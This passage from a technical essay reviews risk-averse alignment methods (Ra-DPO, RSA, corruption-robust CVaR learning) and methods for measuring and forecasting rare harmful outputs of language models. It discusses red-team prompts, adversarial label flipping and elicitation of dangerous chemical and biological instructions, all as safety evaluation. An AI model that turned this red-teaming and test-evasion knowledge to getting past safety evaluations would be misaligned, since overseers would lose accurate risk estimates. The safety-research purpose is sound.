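The dangerous policy has drifted further by the ordinary mean, but the safer policy's CVaR is almost 50 times as high. The table uses the definition of CVaR in the paper's appendix, which averages the highest values. The paper's theory assumes a concave risk measure, which would average the lowest values instead. The safer policy would still have the higher value, at −0.01 compared with −2.30 for the dangerous one.

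The score is the implicit reward with its sign reversed, divided by β, so the tail of high scores contains tokens with low implicit reward. These aren't necessarily bad outcomes, even though the paper's derivation starts from a risk-adjusted value of future text. The implicit reward is computed from the policy under training, on tokens drawn from the reference. If training wrongly makes a dangerous token more likely, that token has a high implicit reward and stays out of this tail.

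Zhang and colleagues' experiments fit the view that Ra-DPO controls drift. They trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on general dialogues. They report reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, and sequential KL divergence, the sum of the divergence at each token. Ra-DPO usually matched or beat the accuracy of a token-level method without CVaR, and it drifted less.

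The paper also reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval of 55.7 per cent for the better version of Ra-DPO, 44.7 for DPO and 53.0 for the best other method. Ra-DPO's advantage depends on the length correction. Without it, all the methods scored between 51.1 and 53.5 per cent, with stated uncertainties of nearly 2 points. It is also unclear which model they were compared against, because the paper names both a GPT-4 model and an open model with 12 billion parameters. It would be surprising if models this small beat GPT-4 half the time.

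The appendix repeats these measurements for more settings and, in one experiment, for three training runs. Neither the appendix nor the main text reports a quantile or CVaR of response quality. The conference version acknowledges that Ra-DPO "may not be fully effective" for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because it is designed to limit the damage that drift does to a model's abilities. For safety, the paper recommends adding risk measures to methods that model a separate cost.

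### RSA adds a safety cost

RSA follows that recommendation. It builds on *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. If r is the helpfulness reward, g is a safety score and λ is the weight on safety, the best policy for both goals is proportional to

π_ref · exp((r + λg)/β) = [π_ref · exp(r/β)] · exp(λg/β).

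The term in brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone, apart from a constant. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference policy for safety training with a penalty of β/λ. In theory, the order of the two stages doesn't matter.

This method optimises the average safety score. RSA replaces the average with a nested risk measure, which applies the risk adjustment again at every token. Nesting is much more pessimistic than taking the CVaR of the complete response. Suppose a response has two steps, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing 1 unit of harm. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the total harm is 1.1. The nested version gives 2, because it averages over only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step and so counts harm at both, which happens in only 1 per cent of responses.

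The objective therefore concerns bad outcomes, but the cost doesn't appear in the training loss. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a log ratio of two policies, as in the derivation of DPO. The final loss has the same form as Ra-DPO's, with the policy from the helpfulness stage as the reference. CVaR again applies to drift. The labels mark which response is less harmful but not how harmful either one is.

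The algebra also appears to contain a slip. The paper's formula for the best policy multiplies probabilities by a factor that grows with cost, but the line before it implies the factor should shrink as cost grows. The error doesn't affect the training loss as long as the safer response is labelled as preferred.

Zhang and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts, which are designed to provoke unsafe responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, scored the results. They plotted the distribution of harmlessness scores for each type of red-team prompt, and these plots come much closer to measuring the outcome tail than the Ra-DPO experiments did. The comparison with risk-neutral stepwise training is fairly well controlled, since both methods used nearly identical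 settings. The comparison with Safe RLHF, an older method with a separate cost model, is less controlled because it relies on models that others had trained and released.

The paper concludes that RSA significantly suppresses unlikely but severe responses. The 83 prompts can support a claim about common failures on hard prompts, but they are too few to support one about rare failures. With one response per prompt, the test has a 92 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses. A second safety test uses 569 multi-turn conversations, but with one response each, it would still be more likely than not to miss such a failure.

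In a practical variant of RSA, developers train one model with a deliberately large weight on safety, then average its parameters with those of the helpful model. This avoids having to find the right λ during training. But the averaged model is a new policy, and the theory for the two original models doesn't bound its worst responses.

### Corrupted labels and bad outcomes together

Ni and Lai address both faulty data and bad outcomes in one method, but treat them as separate problems. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. In each episode it completes one run, which a judge compares with a fixed reference run. An adversary sees the correct label for each comparison and may flip it, up to C times in K episodes.

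The method gives less weight to comparisons whose features the agent has rarely seen, because a false label there can distort the reward estimate most. It sets this weight before the label arrives, whereas pair-tail weighting can add weight to a label because the model disagrees with it. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest CVaR of total reward. It assumes the most favourable reward function that the data still allow, and this optimism makes it explore.

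Regret is the gap between the CVaR of the best policy and that of the agent's policy, added up over episodes. When the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions, the bound on regret is, apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, proportional to

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α,

where d is the number of features in the reward and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The first term is the cost of learning from ordinary noisy labels, and the second is the cost of the flips. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the first by about 3.2 and the second by 10. The difference arises because CVaR can give a single run up to 1/α times its normal weight, so an error about the worst runs counts ten times as much.

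This upper bound quantifies the earlier warning that outcome-tail training is sensitive to mistakes in the severity score. Actual damage may be smaller, and the bound becomes weak when some outcomes are catastrophic. For the logistic function, 1/κ is 4 if all reward gaps are close to zero but about 3,000 if they reach 8, because labels provide little information about the exact size of gaps that large.

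In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighted method had consistently lower regret than the same method without weights. Regret is defined by the CVaR of the true reward, so these experiments measured the tail that the method targets. They could do so because experimenters choose the reward in a simulation, whereas an evaluation of a language model needs a judge.

### A test that separates the two tails

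A developer can find out which tail a method improves by measuring both on the same policies. For the pair tail, the developer sets some preference pairs aside before training, computes each policy's loss on them, and reports the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and CVaR. For the outcome tail, each policy generates many responses to each prompt in a test set, and a judge not used in training scores them. The developer then reports the CVaR of all the scores pooled together, as well as the average of the CVaRs computed for each prompt.

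The three-response example, in which response C was catastrophic, shows how far apart the results can be. Here is what the test would find with unlimited data at α = 0.5:

| Policy | CVaR of pair losses (lower is better) | Mean of the worst half of rewards (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.69 | −0.78 |
| Plain DPO | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Pair-tail weighting | 0.68 | −0.46 |
| Outcome-tail aversion | 0.84 | 0.16 |

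Each method ranks first on the tail it targets. Outcome-tail aversion ranks last on pair losses because its margins are larger than the judges' agreement warrants, so every label that contradicts its preference has a high loss. A paper that reported only pair losses would therefore rank outcome-tail aversion last, even though it produces the safest policy.

For a fair comparison, all the policies should have about the same KL divergence from the reference, measured over every test prompt, and the judge's scores must be comparable across prompts. The developer should also report each policy's mean score and how often it refuses harmless requests.

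### How many responses to sample

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95 per cent with p = 0.001 gives

n = log(0.05) / log(0.999) ≈ 2,994,

so about 3,000 responses are needed. Conversely, 3,000 responses without a failure justify the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

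Finding a failure takes far fewer responses than comparing how often two policies fail. Suppose one policy fails once in 1,000 responses and another once in 2,000. An experiment needs roughly 47,000 responses from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The number of different prompts matters as much as the total number of responses. If every prompt fails 1 time in 1,000, then 30 responses to each of 100 prompts work as well as one response to each of 3,000. But if 1 prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do, a random set of 100 prompts will include no failing prompt 90 per cent of the time, no matter how many responses are sampled for each. Pooled CVaR therefore requires many different prompts, and per-prompt CVaR requires many responses to each prompt.

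Small samples also make the per-prompt tail look better than it is. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst tenth averages 0.05, but the lowest of ten sampled scores averages 0.09. Every policy in a comparison should therefore have the same number of responses per prompt.

A judge's errors can hide rare failures too. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 false alarms and 3 real failures. Human reviewers would have to check the lowest-scoring responses before anyone computes CVaR this far into the tail.

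### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows a given behaviour. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts usually looks safe in testing, but across 10,000 such prompts with one response each, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

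The method extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in the test set. It converts each prompt's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Under this fit, −log p for the most dangerous of n prompts falls as a power of n.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the most dangerous in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the forecast is about 0.2 per cent for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the most dangerous in 100,000.

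Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each substance. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

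Most of these experiments computed the model's exact probability of writing a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. A developer who cares about any harmful response, however it is worded, has to estimate the probability by sampling. Most prompts will then produce no failures, and the score is undefined when the estimated probability is zero. Extra samples should therefore go to the prompts that look most dangerous.

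To use the method in a test of outcome-tail training, the developer must define the behaviour as a yes-or-no event by picking a severity threshold, such as a judge's score below a fixed value. The developer can then repeat the forecast for stricter thresholds. The line must also be refitted for every policy, because outcome-tail training is designed to change the part of the distribution that the forecast extends.

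The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's replies. A persistent attacker does adapt them, so a low forecast from ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the risk from deliberate misuse is low.
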